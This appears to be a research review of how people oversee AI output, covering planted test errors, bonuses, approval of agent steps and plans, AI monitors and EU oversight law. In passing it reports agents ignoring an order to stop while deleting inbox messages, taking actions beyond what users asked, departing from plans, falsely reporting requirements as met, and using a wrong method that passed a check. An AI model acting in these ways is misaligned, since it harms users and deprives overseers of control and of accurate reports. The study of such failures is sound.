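Reviewers who can recognise every planted error without effort have no financial reason to check anything else. Recognising only some of them still weakens the incentive. Suppose errors are planted on 5% of tasks and reviewers can spot a third of them at a glance. On the remaining outputs, the chance of a planted error falls to about 3.4%, and effort falls by about a third, from 0.5 to 0.34. The organisation's expected bonus payment nevertheless rises to about 28p per task, because reviewers earn the bonus on the obvious errors without effort.

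Yin and colleagues tested a milder version, in which reviewers thought an ordinary output was 20% less likely to be planted than it actually was. Their method still did better than the alternatives. But they simulated reviewers who behaved exactly as modeled, so the results are weak evidence of how real people would respond.

How quickly reviewers recognise a planted error also matters. If they have to read a whole document to find the false sentence, they have already done the checking by the time they realise it was a test. It does more harm if a strange font or an old date gives the error away before they start reading.

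### The precedent in baggage screening

Airports have planted errors for many years using threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. The US Transportation Security Administration says on its page *Threat Image Projection* that it uses the system daily to test its officers.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe a system that adds a fake item to the scans of between 1% and 4% of bags. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was fake. If it was, the officer examines the scan again without it; otherwise, someone searches the bag. The European Union requires extra training for officers who detect too few fake items, and some airports also reward or penalise officers according to their scores.

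The researchers analysed about 1.2 million fake items shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared officers' scores on these items with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers with higher scores did better in the covert tests, with odds of detection about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in score.

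This is good evidence that planted errors can measure something real. It doesn't show that planted errors make people more careful, because every officer in the study worked with them. Scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the stored images.

Hopkin describes an experiment in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* in which newly trained officers found more threats when threats were common in a session, and the improvement lasted when threats became rare again. This suggests that an organisation could put many planted errors into a short practice session and keep the number in live work low. However, as noted earlier, such sessions also increase false alarms.

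Planted errors that reviewers can recognise as fake are a real problem at airports. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers to rate 600 scans with fake items. The officers judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system had added the item to loose objects in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag. The realism of a planted error therefore depends heavily on where the organisation puts it, so the organisation can improve the test by choosing better places.

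Officers who meet threats only as tests may also stop expecting real ones. Buser and colleagues warn that when the system reports no fake item, an officer may wrongly assume the bag is safe. Airports therefore still need covert tests. An organisation that reviews machine outputs can reduce this risk by telling reviewers about real errors they or their colleagues caught.

### Experiments with bonuses

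The theory assumes that people check more carefully when offered money. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers. Each saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. Half of the workers could earn a 75p bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy, on errors missed or on correct figures rejected.

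This is weak evidence against paying reviewers for accuracy. A typical participant had a one-in-ten chance of winning 75p, worth less than a penny per table on average. People may also have been unable to do better. They caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules, and they couldn't learn the rules from being offered a bonus. The experiment also didn't test the contracting paradox, because four of the seven figures used for scoring were wrong, so careful checking often found an error.

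In the DeepMind fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues offered a much larger bonus, equal to participants' hourly pay, for reaching 80% accuracy, but overall accuracy still didn't rise. Money may work better when extra effort leads directly to catching more errors, as in the maze experiments described earlier, where higher rewards reduced over-reliance.

Beck and colleagues also required some participants to enter the right figure after rejecting one, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Those with the extra step rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. They were slightly more accurate (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. Extra work after a rejection thus acts like a stricter cut-off for rejecting. An organisation that wants more errors caught should make rejecting an output as easy as accepting it.

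Differences between reviewers mattered more than the bonus. Participants with a less favourable attitude to AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Their tendency to reject helped when most of the figures were wrong, but the same people might do more harm than good with a machine that is nearly always right.

#### A bonus for thinking independently

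*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar calculation. Suppose a right answer pays 6p, a wrong one pays nothing, and working out the answer takes effort that the person values at a penny. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone should then accept the machine's answer whenever it is at least 63% likely to be right. Accepting can lower accuracy by up to 17 percentage points, but avoiding that loss isn't worth the effort.

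To change this, the researchers paid people for solving the problem themselves. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants could accept an AI's answer or choose their own from 16 options. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p for every correct answer, plus another 3p if they had solved it themselves. A third earned 3p for every correct answer, plus another 6p if they had solved it themselves and the AI had low confidence on that image.

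| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed in five minutes | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonus on every image changed what people clicked far more than how well they decided. Some participants said they chose to solve a problem even though they already agreed with the AI, because solving it paid more. Rewarding reviewers for each rejection or each independent answer would probably have the same effect.

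Paying a bonus only when the AI was unsure worked better, particularly on images where people had an advantage. The paper reports the overall gain of one percentage point as highly significant, but a difference that small between groups of 60 people is normally well within the range of chance. People in this group also worked more slowly. They gave about 15.4 correct answers each (accuracy multiplied by images completed), compared with 16.3 without any bonus.

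None of these experiments combined a bonus for catching planted errors with a machine that is rarely wrong, which is the case the theory covers. An organisation considering such a bonus could offer it to half of its reviewers for a few months, plant the same errors for everyone, and compare how many real errors each group catches and how many correct outputs it rejects.

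## Reviewing long texts, code and the actions of AI agents

A label or a copied figure gives the reviewer one thing to check. Reports, computer programs and the work of AI agents are harder to review. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions itself, such as running commands or buying tickets.)

A single verdict on a long output covers many claims. Suppose a report makes 50 claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong. About 64% of such reports contain at least one error. If a reviewer checks every claim and catches and corrects 60% of the errors, about 33% of the reports still go out with at least one error. At three minutes per claim, the check takes two and a half hours. The reviewer should be able to reject individual claims, because rejecting the whole report over one wrong date also discards the correct claims.

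Correctness also depends on requirements that nobody has stated. A user who asks an agent to plan a trip probably hasn't said whether it may read their bank transactions to work out a budget. Developers expect code to be secure and easy to maintain even if they asked only for a feature. The reviewer therefore has to work out some of the requirements while checking the output.

Some agent actions can't be undone. A reviewer who rejects a draft email can rewrite it, but rejecting one that the agent has already sent achieves little. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and ignored her order to stop. Separate software therefore has to hold back each risky action until a person approves it, because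 the agent may ignore an instruction to wait.

### Approving steps, plans or finished work

| | Approving each step | Approving a plan | Reviewing finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | One proposed action, such as a command or a purchase | The intended steps, before work starts | The report, the program or the final result |
| Main cost | An interruption for every action | Reading and revising one plan per task | Understanding unfamiliar work, and checking it again after each fix |
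| Typical misses | A dangerous action among many routine ones | Choices that arise later, and departures from the plan | A wrong method with a plausible result, and defects that no test covers |
| Can it prevent an irreversible action? | Yes | Only if the plan includes the action | No |

#### Approval of each step

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which has the latest figures from the maker of a coding agent.

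An approval rate can't show how many bad actions users catch. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. One user rejects all 10, along with 20 harmless ones. Another user rejects 30 harmless requests and approves all 10 dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%.

The rejection rate sets an upper limit on how many unacceptable requests users could have caught. If 6% of requests were unacceptable, users who reject only 3% would have let through at least half of the unacceptable ones. But the rate covers only the requests that users still see, and 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

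Measuring the catch rate requires a test with known errors. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were in a coding study, and in each session replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

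An automated check called auto mode blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands. It let 116 through, and the testers caught only six of those, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it sells the product and was making auto mode the default. The testers' own files were not at risk, which may have made them careless. The comparison also omits auto mode's false rejection rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks. Still, the testers' catch rate is so low that step-by-step approval looks like weak protection in a long coding session.

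People can do better when there are fewer requests and each is easy to understand. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who approved or refused each action blocked 60% of the overreaching ones and allowed 94% of those the task required, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Every request described the action in plain words, and more than a third of the actions were overreaching, a far larger share than most agents would attempt.

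Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When later asked to approve overreach, they approved 67% of it, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Yan doesn't establish why, and part of the rules group was not randomly assigned. But the result suggests that standing rules are most useful when they make the decision in advance, for instance by always allowing drafts and never allowing permanent deletion.

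*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends matching permissions to risk and letting users roll back mistakes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds that agents should prefer reversible actions, such as saving a draft or moving a file to a recycle bin. A person who rejects an action after the agent has taken it can then still undo the damage.

Reviewers can also watch an agent as it works, although this takes up much of the time the agent was meant to save. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's plan and its actions, and they became less aware of the manipulative designs.

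#### Approval of a plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they seem to consider plans more carefully than single commands. But this figure doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans, because they may reject a sound plan if they prefer another approach or have changed their mind.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Many drafted plans with their agents, because changing a design takes less work than changing finished code. Several then treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, which is risky because agents can depart from a plan. One developer described an agent that made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere in the same project.

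An agent also makes choices that no plan could have listed, such as what to do when a website doesn't show a price the agent needs. A reviewer who has approved the plan still has to check the result against it and find out what the agent assumed.

#### Review of the finished work

Developers in the same interviews found agents' code hard to review because they hadn't written it. When they asked for a fix, the agent might also change other parts, so they felt they had to review everything again. Showing reviewers what changed between versions gives them less to read, but a small change can still break something elsewhere.

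Many developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that assumption is wrong by giving 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes had a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they often missed the defects that passed the checks while feeling confident. Some saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it.

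An agent can also do damage while producing good code, for example by deleting a file the program didn't need. *From Delegation to Action Approval* therefore recommends reviewing code and approving actions separately.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats these forms of review as complementary and suggests choosing among them by the length and stakes of the task. For a long task, a reviewer could reasonably approve the plan, let the agent take reversible steps, require approval for the few irreversible ones and then review the result. This keeps approval requests rare enough for people to read them.

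### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested how well people find errors in an agent's work. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that browses the web and lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

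#### The existing interface

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in:

- one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket
- five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site
- ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes

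On the aquarium task, the agent usually went wrong by guessing the youth price when it couldn't find it. This happened six times. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. Participants found the list of steps long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

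#### Three kinds of summary

In the second study, participants used one of three summaries to judge whether an agent's finished answer was right. A flowchart showed the steps in order. A written explanation linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and the assumptions the agent had made.

| | Flowchart | Written explanation | Specification |
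|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct verdicts on right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this by showing a sensible sequence of steps without the details that contained the errors. Each summary came with different tasks, though, which may explain some of the differences.

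#### The new interface

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full list of steps. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
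| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Errors found | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

(The counts follow from the published averages.)

People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but they didn't find more of them. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting two fewer correct answers. People who missed an error were more confident that the answer was correct.

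One likely reason is that the interface relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick beside that requirement. The researchers also note that participants could use the web freely and that many did the task themselves, which may have narrowed the differences in results.

With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. Even the gain in speed is uncertain, because its confidence interval includes zero. The catch rate stayed at 54%, but an organisation that judged such an interface by its users' speed and confidence would have called it a success.

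### Whether agents wear down the skills of their reviewers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents overload reviewers and, with prolonged use, also weaken the skills that reviewing requires, such as critical judgement and knowledge of the subject. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators who lose practice, and Mitchell and colleagues extend it to people who approve an agent's work rather than doing it themselves.

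There is good evidence that attention fades within a session. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is an example, although it may reflect growing trust as well as tiredness. The evidence that skills fade over months is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which reported a risk of deskilling after the doctors had worked with AI. Detecting abnormalities is much like reviewing, but these doctors weren't supervising agents, and an observational study can't rule out other causes.

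They also cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is far from showing that someone has become worse at finding errors. Dhanorkar and colleagues, whom they also cite, interviewed each developer only once, so the interviews can show shortcuts but not a decline in skill. One developer had released code in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. This isn't an example of losing a skill, because the developer had never been able to check code in that language.

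Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to read, agents may learn to produce work that people approve without checking. This is plausible, but they describe it as a potential problem and give no case in which it has been measured.

Many of their remedies are sensible even if skills fade only slightly. They suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and planted errors to show when a reviewer's judgement is getting worse. They also recommend that reviewers record their own view first, although this had mixed results in the experiments described earlier.

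#### The Data & Society report

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that a person in the loop is not enough. To intervene in time, users need to understand the agent, see what it is doing and have real control over it. Passi and Singh hold that the companies that build and deploy agents must provide these conditions. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell and the study of developers, so the three works aren't independent support for one view.

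The report's best evidence comes from a biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the result passed the automatic check. The researchers found the fault only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

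This is a convincing example of a correct result hiding a wrong method. The researchers did find the fault, so it doesn't show that people can't oversee agents. But they were experts whose job was to test agents, and few ordinary users have that much time and knowledge. The report gives another example of the work involved, in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

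Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps and reasoning behind it. The interface in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues worked similarly, and people found no more errors with it. Such links may save time, but the available evidence doesn't show that they help people catch a larger share of errors.

### Language models as first reviewers

An organisation can have a second AI model review the work first and send a person only the work it rejects. This helps if the model catches most errors without rejecting too much good work.

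In *Beyond accuracy*, which shares its main title with the public services study mentioned earlier, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five language models in this role. The models reviewed restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements, such as good food and a low price. Each recommendation either met all the requirements or broke exactly one, and the customer reviews provided always contained evidence of the error. The researchers varied how fully the recommending assistant described its checks, from no description to a detailed one in which the assistant claimed to have verified the requirement that its recommendation broke.

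The longer accounts did not hide the errors. Across all the models, the catch rate was at least 99% with every type of account. But three of the models rejected many more correct recommendations:

| Reviewing model | False rejections with no account | False rejections with the longest account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-next-80b | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax-m2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-27b | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% |

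(The order of the two Claude models in the last row is not significant, since neither changed reliably.)

The DeepMind fact-checking study showed that an AI's reasoning and verdict shifted people's criterion toward acceptance, whereas a longer account shifted these three models' criterion toward rejection. The models seem to have treated each extra claim as another thing to confirm.

False rejections on this scale defeat the purpose of using a model as the first reviewer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the model catches them all. With a false rejection rate of 96%, it sends 961 outputs to a person, which filters out almost nothing. At 22%, it sends 236, of which about 8.5% are wrong, compared with 2% of the original 1,000.

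About 60% of the false rejections occurred because the model couldn't match a customer review to its restaurant. Adding the restaurant's name to each review cut the highest false-rejection rate from 96% to 65%. An organisation should therefore label the evidence and consider withholding the agent's own account from the reviewing model. It shouldn't rely on the model's confidence, because Qwen's confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one.

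The test used only 19 tasks, and the evidence of each error was in plain view, so we can learn little from it about hidden errors, such as the single fly. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark for this harder problem. It tests whether AI monitors can find important choices that an agent made without telling its user, and point to the evidence. A reliable list of such choices would help a reviewer more than another overall verdict, because unnoticed assumptions caused many of the errors on the aquarium task.

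### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a computer can do far more of the reviewer's work. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI model, according to *Understanding AI*'s *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Someone reading one line a second for six hours a day would need 787 days to read it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) says the community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that further computer checks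 from outside the company also confirmed the result.

Nobody had to judge each step or trust Claude's account of its work, but people still had to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, must have a real part of one half. If the formal statement had also left out some other zeros, Lean would have accepted a proof of a weaker theorem. Reviewers also have to check that the proof adds no assumptions. But the statement and its definitions are short compared with the proof, so experts can examine them closely.

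Developers can use the same approach for software by writing down exactly what a program must do and having a computer check a proof that it does so. A proof is stronger than testing because it covers every case in the specification, while tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said that people could stop reading the code altogether if the tests captured exactly what the designer wanted. A proof comes closer to making it safe to stop reading the code, but it does not detect a requirement that the specification leaves out.

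For many tasks, writing the specification is the hard part. Ticket prices at the aquarium varied by day, and the participants who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. A computer could check the arithmetic for any of these prices, but the family would still have to decide which one they meant.

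## Giving the reviewer authority and meeting the law

Many organisations add a reviewer because a law requires one. The main legal texts describe what the reviewer must be able to do, but they don't set the share of errors the reviewer must catch or explain how to reach it. An organisation could meet every requirement in these texts and still have a reviewer who misses most errors.

### What the law requires

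#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides the work between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results
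- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the details depend on the system and its use.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

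A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum uses where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Suppose each of the two people performs like the reviewer in the earlier examples, who catches 60% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs. If their mistakes are independent, together they stop 84% of wrong matches but reject nearly 10% of correct ones. They will stop fewer wrong matches if both confuse the same faces, or if the second person knows that the first has already confirmed the match.

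The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to these dates:

| Type of system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas, such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan on a further extension, because the new dates don't depend on when technical standards are ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

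#### Decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but a person who has consented can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

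The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer in name only. But if the reviewer signs off decisions without looking at them, it is hard to argue that a person made them.

Under regulations that California's privacy agency finalised in 2025, a person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the machine's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A 2024 California law, SB 1120, requires a physician or another qualified health professional, rather than AI, to make any decision by a health insurer to deny treatment as medically unnecessary.

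### Questions to ask about a particular reviewer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* gives four conditions for an effective overseer. They are easier to check for a particular person than for a job description. Suppose Anna works in recruitment and reviews applications that an AI system proposes to reject.

| Condition | Questions about Anna | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Can she reverse a rejection herself? Does the applicant then go through to the next stage? | A manager usually restores the AI's decision |
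| Access to knowledge | Can she see the whole application and what the AI used? Does she know where the AI tends to fail, and on what grounds she may overrule it? | She sees only a score |
| Self-control | Does she have enough time for each case? Can she take a break when her attention fades? | Her daily quota leaves 30 seconds per application |
| Fitting intentions | Does she gain anything by accepting a wrong rejection, or lose anything by overturning it? | Her bonus depends on how fast she clears the queue |

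Her manager shouldn't answer all of these from memory. To check the first condition, someone can look up the last ten rejections Anna overturned and see what happened to the applicants. If none of the applicants got any further, her "reject" button is what *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* calls a pseudo-option.

Intentions are harder to check, because a conscientious person can have conflicting duties. The paper gives the example of an HR manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct an unfair result is to invite someone who looks weaker on paper, the manager can't fully meet both duties. Giving the oversight role to someone else would remove the conflict.

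Requiring Anna to explain her decisions may make her more attentive. But extra work can discourage reviewers from overruling a machine, as it did in the greenhouse gas experiment. Her employer should therefore ask for an equally short explanation whether she accepts or overturns a rejection.

The AI Act's requirements largely overlap with these conditions. The power to override or stop the system corresponds to the first condition, and understanding the system and its output corresponds to the second. The Act barely addresses the reviewer's intentions, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* points out that Article 14's list doesn't mention understanding the system's inputs. For Anna, understanding the inputs would include knowing whether the AI had read an applicant's whole CV.

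The paper also describes as odd the list's inclusion of automation bias but not other biases, tiredness or lack of motivation. Awareness of automation bias is weak protection, since many participants in the DeepMind fact-checking study followed wrong verdicts despite the warnings.

The four conditions come from conceptual work, and the paper deliberately leaves open how much power or knowledge is enough. Anna could appear to satisfy all four and still miss half the errors, so her employer also needs to test how many she catches.

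### Authority over the system as well as the case

Suppose Anna notices that the AI keeps rejecting people who took time off to raise children. She can overturn each rejection that reaches her, but she can't repair the AI, so it will go on making the same mistake, including in cases she never sees.

The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, deals with this by dividing oversight into three layers:

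- Real-time oversight corrects single outputs. This is Anna's job.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs. A developer who finds one can retrain or redesign the system.
- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer might insist on retraining after complaints.

In the framework's hospital example, a radiologist can override a wrong reading, a governance committee can restrict the AI to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. A deployer should be able to name the person in each role and say how Anna would reach them. Otherwise, the person who notices a risk may be unable to tell anyone who can act on it, and the deployer will struggle to meet its duty to suspend a risky system.

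The framework also divides the reviewer's access to knowledge into three requirements: the information must be available, the reviewer must notice it, and the reviewer must interpret it correctly. A screen crowded with warnings may meet only the first.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for recording each person's tasks and authority, and how they pass on problems. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two official overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The same could happen when two people must confirm a biometric match. The trials showed that the template can reveal problems on paper, but the researchers didn't measure whether reviewers then caught more errors.

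### The case against oversight rules

The best-known criticism of these laws is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies from around the world. Some, such as the GDPR, restrict fully automated decisions, while others, such as Canada's directive on automated decision-making, emphasise human discretion.

Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies require of them. If that is right, requiring a reviewer leaves a faulty algorithm unfixed but makes it look safe enough to use. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency that used it and the company that sold it can blame the person who approved the decision.

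Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", much the same idea as the "liability sponge" described earlier. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame to protect the reputation of the system and its makers.

Suppose Anna's employer gives her 30 seconds to review each application, and she approves a discriminatory rejection. The employer can truthfully say that a person made the final decision, even though its time limit made careful review impossible.

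*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* holds that a reviewer who lacked power, knowledge or self-control isn't morally responsible, so Anna isn't to blame for an error she had no time to find. Responsibility can also be shared, so if she had enough time and ignored an obvious error, both she and her employer may be at fault. Courts may apply different rules when deciding legal responsibility. An employer can make unfair blame less likely by recording in advance how much time, information and authority it gives each reviewer.

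#### Replies to Green

Some reviewers do correct errors. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County often made up for risk scores that were too low. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine say people have intervened successfully when their self-driving cars were getting into danger. But the same article describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked.

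These examples suggest that human review can work. They don't justify a law that assumes it will, because success depends on the task, the reviewer and conditions such as the child-welfare workers' access to the original records.

Green proposes that institutions approve both the algorithm and its human oversight before anyone uses them. An agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine the case before approval.

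If Anna worked for a public agency, this would mean testing her and her colleagues on applications with known errors before the launch. If they missed too many, the agency would have to change the design or do without the AI. This testing is a better safeguard than checking that the agency has appointed a reviewer. But an approval committee can become a formality too, and its evidence goes out of date when the supplier updates the AI. The agency would need a rule about which changes require a new test.

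Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the AI Act explicitly requires evidence that reviewers catch errors, although the researchers in The Parliament Magazine argued that the Act should require tests of whether they do. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, shares some of Green's concerns. It says that simply adding a person doesn't ensure better outcomes, and that organisations shouldn't use that person to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

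### Whether reviewers make decisions fairer

Lawmakers often want a reviewer to protect people from unfair treatment. Two large experiments with professionals give reasons to doubt that reviewers do this, but the experiments measured different kinds of unfairness.

#### Teachers correcting marks

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, then gave their own. The proposed mark was always wrong. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

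The researchers measured what they call the grading fairness gap, which is the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have a gap of 3 points. These were the average gaps:

| Proposed mark | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The paper's main finding is that the gap for harsh marks was 22% larger when the mark supposedly came from an AI. That figure is based on an effect of 0.30 points, estimated with a statistical model that adjusts for differences between teachers. The unadjusted difference in the table is 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient marks, the source made no significant difference.

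The label therefore had a modest effect. It is more worrying that, even when almost given the answer, teachers stayed well over a point from the fair mark on average, regardless of who had supposedly proposed the first mark. The experiment didn't compare groups of students, so it can't show whether teachers discriminated against any group.

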